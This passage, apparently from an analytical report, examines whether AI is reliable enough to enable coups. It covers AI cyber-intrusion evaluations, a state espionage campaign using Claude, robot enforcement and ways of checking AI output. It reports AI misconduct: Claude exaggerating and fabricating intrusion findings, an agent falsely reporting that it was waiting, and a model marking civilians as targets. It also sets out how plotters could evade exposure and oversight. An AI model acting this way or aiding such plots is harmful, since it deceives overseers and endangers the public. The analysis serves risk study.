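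AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original research of a kind it hadn't seen in earlier tests. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help, but he says the test isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI has measured p much better than it had in April, but it still hasn't measured e.

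### What OpenAI's Critical rating establishes

Three months before the Zero Energy results, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber skill, the first model it rated that way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

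The evidence in that announcement fits the first condition better than the second. In tests led by experts, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a protected browser and a protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Two programs are not "many" critical systems, and exploiting a flaw in one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. OpenAI also rated its own model. The rating obliged it to strengthen its safeguards and delay some work, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate, although reporting dangerous capabilities also advertises the model.

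The rating doesn't establish how often an attack on a real organisation would succeed, or how often its staff would notice. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, came closer to measuring these rates in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate on long simulated operations rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, but scores on short tasks that test evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

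Suppose, for illustration, that half of all failed attempts expose the attacker. Raising the success rate per attempt from 27% to 59% then raises the chance of succeeding before exposure from 43% to 74%. If only 5% of the weaker model's failures exposed it, its chance would be 88%, higher than the stronger model's 74%.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets. But OpenAI and AISI both use "hardened" to describe systems that the model did break into, so the word evidently covers a wide range of protection.

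A plotter would also have to get the model to comply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence conflicts on whether it attacks only the targets it is given. It never attacked systems outside its task in OpenAI's test, but it did worse than its predecessor in AISI's simulation, which tested for unrequested attacks. An agent that adds its own targets would raise e, because each extra target has an owner who might notice.

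### An espionage campaign that AI mostly carried out

Spies have already used AI that fails often. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into the networks of technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

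Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking was much less of an obstacle to this campaign, because an operator can find out that a password is false by spending a few minutes trying it.

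Outside experts doubt that AI did so much of the work. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, finds the 90% figure hard to accept. She describes the operation as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thinks ordinary automation could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in AI, thinks many details are plausible but probably overstated. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces others would need to check its account.

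These doubts mean that AI could have saved the group a lot less labour than Anthropic believes. They matter less for the question of retries, because Ajao finds it believable that only a minority of the targets were compromised and that people had to correct false results. Those two details make this a case of an operation surviving many failures.

The campaign ended because Anthropic noticed unusual activity on its service. It banned the accounts over the following ten days and warned the organisations affected. Like several propagandists, the operators exposed themselves by using another company's AI. They also had to mislead Claude about what the work was for. Running their own model would have avoided both problems, but that model would have been less capable.

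### The same skill in two operations

How much exposure matters depends on what the intruder wants. Suppose an agent gets into a network in three tries out of ten, as Mythos Preview first did in the simulation. Suppose also that defenders notice one in five of its failures, and work out who was behind one in 20 of those they notice.

If the plotters only want to read officials' messages over several months, a failure that defenders notice but can't trace does them little harm. In that case e is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, and the agent has a 98% chance of getting in before anyone identifies its operators. If it then has a 5% chance of being discovered each month, it has a 54% chance of staying hidden for a year. Even if defenders discover it in the eighth month, the plotters will already have seven months of messages.

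If the same agent had to silence the phone networks at three in the morning, as troops left their barracks, it would have only one try, so its chance of success would stay at 30%. If four separate networks all had to fail at that hour, even an agent with a 90% chance against each one would succeed only 66% of the time. A partial success may be worth very little, as Turkey's coup plotters found in 2016.

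Exposure is also harder to avoid. Technicians who discover the intrusion at two o'clock can warn the government without knowing who is responsible, so e is 0.2 rather than 0.01. A successful attack also raises the alarm, because every officer whose phone goes dead knows that something is happening. It may also prevent people from hearing the plotters' own announcement.

Plotters could spend months getting into the networks beforehand, retrying as often as they dared, so most of the job resembles espionage. But they would get only one try at the last step, which they can't fully rehearse without causing the outage. They may also lose access before then because someone replaced a server.

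Plotters couldn't leave the whole cyber operation until the night of the coup. If an agent had started when President Yoon declared martial law and taken as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy, it would have finished early the next afternoon, almost 13 hours after the National Assembly voted to lift martial law.

An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 is the closest recent case of disruption. The department took some online services down on a Friday and was still trying to restore them on Monday. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed of the activity suggested the attackers had used AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. IBTimes UK cautions that this isn't a completed forensic finding.

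A weekend without communications would be more than enough for a coup, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers chose when the services stopped. Pensions and benefits continued as normal. Burnham also ordered an urgent review of cyber defences across the government, which would have put any plotters hiding in another ministry's network at greater risk of discovery.

A president who attempts a self-coup may not need to break into the phone networks, because he can order the phone companies to switch them off. He then depends on the companies' staff to obey.

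### When the defenders have similar AI

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. AISI and the NCSC recommend this in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes tests of frontier models in the government's own defences. Computer Weekly reports that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, has a blueprint for a national system of defensive AI agents. These are plans and trials, so they provide little evidence of how well such a defence would work.

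Equal skill may not be enough for defenders. Suppose a network has five serious flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one first. The defenders find all five first only about 3% of the time. If a head start raises their chance to 95% for each flaw, they find all five first 77% of the time. Even then, they have to fix the flaws before anyone else finds them, which is why the NCSC wants organisations to make fixes within hours instead of days.

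Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their best models. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend that access to defenders. But these head starts are getting shorter. AISI found in 2026 that leading downloadable models matched the cyber performance of closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects downloadable models to reach GPT-6 Astra's level during 2027.

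The size of such leads also matters if a small group tries to hack an army of automated weapons and turn it on the government. Davidson and colleagues argue that this would need a large lead in cyber skill over everyone else. An army would presumably use the best AI it could get to search its own weapons for flaws, so attackers with the same AI would often find that the army had already fixed the flaws they discovered.

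This argument can hold even though attackers with no lead usually found at least one flaw first in the race to find five, because commanding an army takes more than getting in once. The attackers would have to take over several systems and hold them for hours, while owners with equally good AI tried to win them back or switched them off. If they needed five systems and had an independent 60% chance of taking each, they would get all five about 8% of the time. The argument is weaker for an army that runs everything on the same software, since one flaw might let attackers into every weapon at once.

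It is also hard to tell how many months make a large lead. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of 4 to 7 months means completing tasks about two to three times as long. One generation of models can still determine whether an attack on a particular target succeeds. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and its successor always succeeded. People who can use a new model before its release, including staff at the company that built it, would be best placed to exploit such a lead. None of the tests described here involved weapons, so they don't show whether a lead of that size would be enough to seize an army.

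### Ratings

| Task | Length of one unit | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information over months: one intrusion | Minutes to hours, sometimes days to weeks | Recoverable |
| Disabling communications at a fixed hour: one coordinated disruption | Days to weeks, including preparation | Able to end the attempt |
| Seizing automated weapons by hacking: one takeover | Days to weeks, perhaps months | Able to end the attempt |

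The rating for gathering information assumes that defenders can rarely trace a failed intrusion to the people behind it. A foreign service that tries 30 organisations and needs to get into only a few could fail at most of them and still succeed, as GTG-1002 apparently did. But for plotters inside the state, one traced intrusion could lead to their arrest, which would move the task into the worst category.

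The rating for disabling communications applies to a coup that depends on disabling them. If the troops can win while communications still work, the plotters might recover from a failed disruption. During entrenchment, a ruler who fails to block a network can usually try again the next day.

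## How reliable must machines be to replace soldiers and police?

A plotter who took over an army of automated weapons would still need them to do the work of soldiers and police. This work, armed enforcement, is the use or threat of force to make people comply. It includes guarding a site, patrolling, arresting a person, facing a crowd and fighting other troops. All of these can be divided into tasks that last minutes or hours, so their length is rarely the obstacle to automating them. They differ much more in the consequences of a single error.

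### Five jobs with different margins for error

A guard's shift lasts about 8 to 12 hours, and little happens in most of it. Guards can sometimes let many people past and still succeed. In Seoul, Yoon's troops had to keep at least 150 of the Assembly's 300 members out of the chamber to prevent a majority. If each member had an independent 40% chance of getting in, about 120 would get in, and there would almost never be the 151 needed for a majority. At 50%, the outcome would be close to a coin toss. In fact, 63% got in and voted. Guards who stopped three members in five would therefore have been good enough, as long as their mistakes were independent. But a machine that misjudged one side gate could let everybody in through it, and a machine that shot a member might harm the plotters more than one that let him in.

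A patrol also lasts a shift, but its errors usually do little harm. If it stops the wrong driver during a curfew, it delays the driver by ten minutes without hurting the ruler. If it misses someone in a side street, its presence still keeps other people indoors.

An arrest takes minutes to hours and is probably the hardest of these jobs for a machine to do physically. The machine has to find the person, get through the door, restrain him without killing him and take him away. If a shopkeeper escapes, the police can come back tomorrow, but they may not get a second chance at a rival like Yeltsin. Accidentally killing such a rival may be no better than letting him escape, because he can no longer order his guards to stand down and his supporters may be angrier.

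A confrontation with a crowd can last from minutes to days, but the decisions that matter most take seconds. Suppose 200 armed robots face a crowd for six hours, and each decides once a minute whether someone is about to attack. Together they make 72,000 decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a wrongful killing, there is a 51% chance of at least one wrongful killing.

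Human troops make fatal mistakes too. In Moscow in 1991, three young men died in a clash between protesters and armoured vehicles, hours before the defence minister ordered his troops out of the city. Nobody knows how much the deaths influenced him, but they gave hesitant officers some idea of what storming the parliament would involve.

A strike on other troops takes minutes, though a battle can last for days. Misses are normal, and the attacker can usually fire again. Hitting a unit that was staying out of the fight is much worse, since that may force it to choose a side. Machines may make this error more often in a coup than in a foreign war, because both sides have the same vehicles and uniforms.

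### What machines have done in combat and policing

The best-documented improvement is in hitting targets. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, for which it interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone makers. The study reports that drones hit their targets about 10% to 20% of the time when an operator steers them throughout, and about 70% to 80% when AI handles the navigation. As a result, Ukrainian forces often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

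The formula for retries gives a similar answer. Eight drones that each have a 15% chance of hitting have a 73% chance of at least one hit, slightly less than a single drone with a 75% chance.

These hit rates didn't come from a controlled trial. They date from early 2025, and both the drones and the defences against them have probably changed since then. "Hit" is also a loose term, because the forces expect a strike within a reasonable radius of the target, not at an exact point. That may be accurate enough to stop a lorry, but not to remove one person from a crowd.

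Ukraine wants to take its soldiers out of direct combat, but this was still an ambition at the time of CSIS's study. The study found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield, and people still decided whether to attack. Bad weather could blind the sensors, and the software had trouble following fast or camouflaged targets. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones in total.

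In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that survived drove back. The attack succeeded, but people operated the robots remotely, so a plotter using them would still depend on soldiers who might refuse. AI navigation reduces the number of operators needed, and CSIS reports that a new operator can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

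Machines have a much shorter record of controlling people. A Russian prisoner quoted in the study had seen only drones on the battlefield and met Ukrainian soldiers only when he surrendered. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade claimed that its drones and ground robots had also taken prisoners, by forcing Russian soldiers to surrender and leading them to Ukrainian lines. Those soldiers had just watched the machines attack their position and had decided to cooperate. A robot would have more trouble controlling someone who resisted, such as a politician who locked his office door.

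Police robots have had similar limits. In Dallas in 2016, after hours of negotiation had failed, police killed a gunman with a remotely operated robot carrying explosives. The robot couldn't have arrested him. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023. It couldn't climb stairs, officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it within months. Both machines are old, so they are weak evidence of what a police robot could do in 2026.

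A recent test shows how badly general AI models can judge whom to attack. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, showed several of them computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in one scene. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. On real satellite photographs of a school beside a military compound in Iran, Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable".

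None of these models controlled a weapon, and Ukraine's drones use much smaller programs trained for narrower jobs. The result for the school still matters because the model repeatedly made the same serious error, and an army that relied on one such model might make that error everywhere.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, argued in public about whether AI is reliable enough for this kind of work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass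 surveillance of Americans.

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026), meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. He supported partly autonomous weapons like Ukraine's and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on making such systems more reliable, and that the department hadn't accepted.

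Amodei gave no failure rate, but he compared the machines with professional troops, who are supposed to protect civilians as well as win. Someone seizing power might accept much worse judgement from machines, as long as it didn't turn people he needed against him.

The government held that the military decides how to use its tools. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Department of War, not a technology company. By then President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

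The government also raised reliability in court, specifically the risk that a model would refuse requests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Department of War feared people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The department's evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

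A plotter would need an AI that could identify the right people and would obey an illegal order to act against them. Training it to be more careful about the law might reduce wrongful killings but also make it more likely to refuse such an order.

Two federal courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, a judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing national security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

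Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

Neither ruling depended on whether AI can control weapons reliably. But the dispute shows that a government may want fewer restrictions than a developer thinks safe, and may look for another supplier. OpenAI's contracts with the department also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a contract does little to stop someone who is already breaking the law.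 The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude.

### Is a tenth of the army enough?

In the AXRP interview, Davidson argues that a plotter could seize power with only 10% of an automated army secretly loyal to him, as long as the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Davidson and colleagues point out that human coups by a few battalions have also relied on the rest of the army not intervening.

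A plotter who needs only part of an automated army can tolerate less reliable machines. Suppose the army has 100 units, and a failure by any unit that takes part ruins the coup. If all 100 had to take part, each would need to be about 99.9% reliable for the coup to have a 90% chance of success. If only ten take part, each needs to be only about 99% reliable, so it can fail ten times as often.

But the plotter still needs the whole army to be reliable, because the other 90 units must stay out of it. If each has an independent 1% chance of intervening against him, the chance that none does is only 40%. To raise that to about 91%, he needs each unit to stay out 99.9% of the time.

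Staying inactive is easier for a machine than storming a building, but these machines would be on duty and under government orders to defend it. They would ignore those orders only if their software treated them as disputed or if the plotters blocked them. A developer might program machines to do nothing when orders conflict, so that nobody could use them in a coup. The same rule would stop them from defending the government against the tenth of the machines that had been tampered with.

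The calculation overstates the plotters' risk if they can defeat a few units that intervene. If each of the 90 units still has a 1% chance of intervening, the probability that five or more do is about 0.2%. But in Singh's theory, even a single battalion that visibly resists can show everyone else that the coup isn't settled.

Shared software would help the plotters here, because correlation between steps raises the chance of success whenever every step has to work. If each of the 90 units has a 1% chance of intervening, the chance that none does is 40% when they decide independently and 99% when they all decide alike. In the remaining 1% of cases, all 90 intervene.

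Plotters could also use spare loyal units to make up for unreliable ones, but only for some kinds of failure. If ten units are each 90% reliable and each has its own building to take, the chance that all succeed is 35%. If the plan needs only five buildings and sends two units to each, either of which can do the job, the chance rises to 95%. The spare units help if a unit fails by getting stuck in traffic, but if it fails by killing a bystander, sending two units to each building instead of one roughly doubles the risk.

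For now, most of the other 90% would be people, and they might not react to robots as they would to fellow soldiers. When a respected regiment joins a coup, officers elsewhere learn that some of their colleagues support it. A column of robots outside parliament shows that the plotters have weapons, but not that any other officer supports them, so they would still have to persuade human commanders to wait.

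### Brutality, fear and identical machines

A ruler may not mind if his machines sometimes kill the wrong people, because the killings may frighten everyone else into staying home. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square, and crowds blocked the army's first attempt to enter the city. In June, other troops shot their way in and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. The protests ended, and the Communist Party is still in power.

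Killings have also brought rulers down. In Kyiv in February 2014, dozens of protesters were shot dead in one day. Police left the government quarter the next day, many of President Viktor Yanukovych's deputies abandoned him, and he fled the capital. Unlike the ruler in Beijing, he didn't keep enough of his armed forces on his side, though two cases are too few to establish when brutality works.

Robots wouldn't leave a force in disgust, as human soldiers might. Davidson similarly argues that a president with a loyal robot army could order drones to clear a protest that human soldiers might refuse to touch. As machines replace more of the people in a force, there are fewer wavering troops who could turn against the ruler over a wrongful killing, so he can tolerate more such killings. They may still turn his officials, the public and the technicians who maintain the machines against him.

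But machines can fail together for reasons other than disgust. Suppose each of a ruler's 1,000 robots has a 5% chance of being out of action on any given night. If the failures were independent, he would lose about 50 robots a night, which he could manage, but if they were perfectly correlated, he would lose all 1,000 on one night in 20. The cause could be a bad update, a lost signal or a refusal shared by every copy of the software. Hackers might also disable or take over many military systems at once, as *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* discusses.

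An outage might pass unnoticed on a quiet night, but in front of a crowd it could be disastrous for a ruler who depends on fear, because people obey him only while they believe his force works. If 200 robots freeze outside a ministry, the crowd can walk in, and people in other cities may see the video within minutes.

A ruler can reduce this risk by buying machines from several makers or keeping human troops in reserve. Either precaution makes him depend again on some of the people he wanted to replace, because several sets of machines need more engineers to maintain them and human troops can refuse orders.

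### Ratings

| Task | Length of one unit | Cost of one failure during a coup | Cost of one failure during entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a site: one shift at one post | Minutes to hours | Able to end the attempt | Recoverable |
| Patrolling: one shift | Minutes to hours | Recoverable | Absorbed |
| Arresting a person: one arrest | Minutes to hours | Able to end the attempt | Absorbed or recoverable, depending on the person |
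| Facing a crowd: one confrontation | Minutes to hours, sometimes days | Able to end the attempt | Able to end the attempt |
| Fighting other troops: one strike | Minutes to hours | Recoverable | Recoverable |

The ratings for guarding and arrest during a coup apply to the most important sites and people, such as a parliament or a rival president. The rating for patrols assumes that a robot's usual failure is to stop the wrong person or miss someone it should have stopped. A patrol robot that carries a gun and can fire without permission can make the same fatal mistake as a robot facing a crowd.

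The rating for fighting applies to a missed shot, not to an attack on neutral troops, which could end the attempt to seize power. The rating for crowds applies when the ruler still depends on people who might desert him after a killing. With a mostly automated force, he might recover from one wrongful death, but a shared fault that stopped all his machines during a large protest could still bring him down.

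## Can the long tasks be cut into short ones?

Someone has to decide which gate to guard and whom to dismiss before a robot can guard the gate or a program can write the dismissal letter. Planning a whole takeover this way takes weeks or months, but a few people could do it themselves, cut the plan into short orders for AI, check the results and reissue the orders that failed. If AI had to do the planning, a would-be ruler would need AI he could trust for that long, and the argument that power grabs must wait for well-aligned AI would look much stronger.

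### The case for splitting

Bureaucracies already cut long tasks into short ones. A minister sets a policy, officials turn it into rules, and a clerk applies the rules to one file at a time. The clerk doesn't need to understand the policy, and if he gets a file wrong, his supervisor hands it back. Similarly, when spies used Claude in 2025, an operator spent a few minutes reviewing a few hours of its work.

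Splitting also helps because some AI models make more mistakes when the record of their work contains earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named the words one by one and asked for a running total. The models didn't have to plan anything. Qwen3-32B, the best model in one experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Earlier mistakes in the record were part of the cause. Deleting the record helped, and an operator does much the same by giving each short job to a fresh copy of the model.

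Models that reason before they answer didn't have this problem, and some could carry on for much longer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, those figures mean roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude. Both models are now old. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is much simpler than real work.

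The best evidence for splitting comes from a puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to a small, cheap model, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If an answer is right with probability p, and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the right one wins the vote with probability

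p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

The model got roughly one step in a thousand wrong, so without voting it would have made about 1,000 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, voting picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. That makes the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle about 0.1%, and the system made none.

Meyerson and colleagues think that splitting long tasks into short ones could make AI safer, because an agent that handles one small step has little influence and little chance to conspire with other agents. A ruler might also like this, because an agent with so little freedom can hardly stray from its orders.

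But the researchers supplied the strategy, and the steps were nearly all alike. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried a similar method on a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. With 11 pieces on each side, the model o4-mini solved it 76% of the time. With 13 on each side, which takes only 195 moves, it never solved it. The model was wrong more often than right on a few hard steps, and voting makes a wrong answer more likely on such steps. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

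The steps were also too small. When Pushkin and Abbé let the model look several moves ahead at difficult points, it solved the 13-piece puzzle 76% of the time. Different steps were hard for different models, so an operator could get past some of the hard steps by using several models. He would still need to know what a right answer looks like, and two good drafts of a decree won't match word for word the way two correct puzzle moves do.

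### How much checking costs

Suppose AI completes 10,000 units of work a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 20,000 minutes a day, which is the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If people did the work themselves at half an hour per unit, it would take 625 people. AI would therefore replace more than nine in ten workers even if people checked everything it did.

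The 42 checkers would miss many bad units. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the 42 checkers did equally well, and 500 of the 10,000 units were bad, they would catch 220 bad units, miss 280 and send back 950 good ones.

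Other experts do no better. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), scientists who reviewed papers in controlled trials found a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted. AI can also mislead the person checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms read correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

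People may not realise that their checks are inadequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but missed hidden defects because they never ran the check that would have exposed them, and they felt about equally confident on every task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 73 people who use agents and found that they considered the more serious failures harder to notice.

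A ruler could save labour by checking only a sample. If two people check 500 of the 10,000 units and never make a mistake, they find about 25 of the 500 bad ones and let about 475 through. Sampling is much better at detecting correlated failure. If a faulty update doubled the error rate, the sample would contain about 50 bad units instead of 25, and the checkers would probably notice that day.

Whether checking every unit is worth the effort depends on how much harm a missed error would do. If one unit in 20 is bad, a perfect checker spends 40 minutes for every error found, and a checker who catches 44% of errors spends about 90. That is too long for routine propaganda, where most errors do no harm, but well worth it for a fuel order on the night of a coup. Plotters could therefore leave most of the output unchecked and concentrate on the few units where an error could ruin the plot, if they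 can tell in advance which those are.

### Can AI check AI?

Companies with more AI output than their staff can read have begun to let AI review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as its programmers produced more code with AI. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

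AI can check thoroughly when it has a reliable record to compare the work with. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked drafts against companies' financial statements. It caught none of the errors when it could look up no lines, 32% with one line, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A ruler has such records for payrolls and fuel stocks, but not for the loyalty of his generals.

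*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) seems to conflict with that result. It had nine models from seven families vote on how pairs of sentences were related. Their votes were worth only about as much as those of two independent judges, and even their unanimous verdicts were right just 91% of the time.

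Litvak's study counted an error as caught if any system found it, whereas Kohli's took a majority vote, so a correct flag from one model could be outvoted by eight that missed the problem. An operator who sends back every unit that any checker flags will catch more errors but also redo more good work. Litvak didn't measure how many of the flags were mistaken. This approach suits paperwork better than arrests, because a letter is easy to redo.

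### Errors that fall between the orders

A checker who sees one order at a time can approve two orders that don't fit together. For example, one may send the fuel to the northern depot while the other sends the battalion to the southern one. Checking twenty orders singly takes 40 minutes, but they form 190 pairs, and comparing every pair at two minutes each takes more than six hours. A good planner knows which pairs matter, but checkers who receive the work in pieces don't.

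Teams of AI agents often have the information they need to notice such errors but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The researchers had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The mistake was typically made less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 56 runs the mistake was in a plan or policy, so going back to a saved point and trying again would have repeated it. The study included only failures, so it doesn't show how often such teams fail, and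 another model or a person might have classified the mistakes differently.

Missing steps are especially hard to catch. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) includes them among the planning errors that can make a whole task fail, and the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions he had made. If the planners forget to order anyone to watch the back entrance of the parliament, every order they did issue may be carried out perfectly, and no checker will have an order about that entrance to check.

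### Every checker is another person who can talk

Suppose each person who works for a plot has an independent 1% chance of giving it away. With 625 workers, someone almost certainly will. The chance falls to about 34% with 42 checkers and about 2% with two people who check samples. Splitting the work therefore helps a plotter keep a secret even if he has everything checked, but quality is worst with only two checkers, the number that best protects the secret.

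Checkers can also refuse to work. If 42 checkers stop approving orders together, they can block orders as a strike by 625 clerks would have, at least until the ruler decides to send the orders out unchecked.

This matters less during entrenchment, because much of the work looks ordinary. A supervisor can check pension letters without being part of a conspiracy, and may never ask why so many of the letters go to journalists.

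### What resists splitting

Some tasks don't become easier when they are cut up, because the difficult part is a judgement about the whole. Examples are choosing when to act, keeping a secret, bargaining and improvising. These tasks are also hard to learn, for AI and for people, because the feedback comes too late, too rarely or in a misleading form. Sinha's models had a correct total to match at every step, while a plotter may not find out for months whether a decision was right. The evidence on these tasks is historical and thin, so what follows relies mostly on reasoning.

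#### Choosing the moment

AI can collect the facts that bear on the timing of a coup, such as where the loyal battalions are, but deciding whether to act now or wait is a single judgement that the plotters can make only once.

Suppose a plot would succeed 40% of the time if it began today, and ten more weeks of preparation would raise that to 70%. If the risk of discovery is 2% a week, waiting raises the overall chance of success to 57%. If the risk is 10% a week, waiting lowers that chance to 24%. The plotters can't measure the weekly risk. Even afterwards they learn little about it, because they never see what would have happened on another date. Turkey's plotters chose their hour carefully but had to abandon it when an officer gave them away.

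#### Keeping a secret for months

Secrecy can't be assigned as a task, because it depends on everything that everyone in the plot does, including things unrelated to the plan. If a general starts going for long walks, for example, his wife may notice. Even a tiny risk of exposure in each message adds up over months, as it does with propaganda posts. An AI system that handled the messages would create its own records, which a company might be able to read.

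The feedback is misleading, because a quiet week may mean either that nobody suspects anything or that the security service knows about the plot and is waiting to identify more of the people involved. Plotters who take silence as a sign of success may become careless when they need more caution.

#### Bargaining with commanders and officials

A conversation with a general lasts an hour, and AI could draft what to say in it. The persuasion experiments suggest that the draft might be good. But those experiments measured opinions on policies such as hospital funding, not the willingness to risk one's life that a general would need to help seize power.

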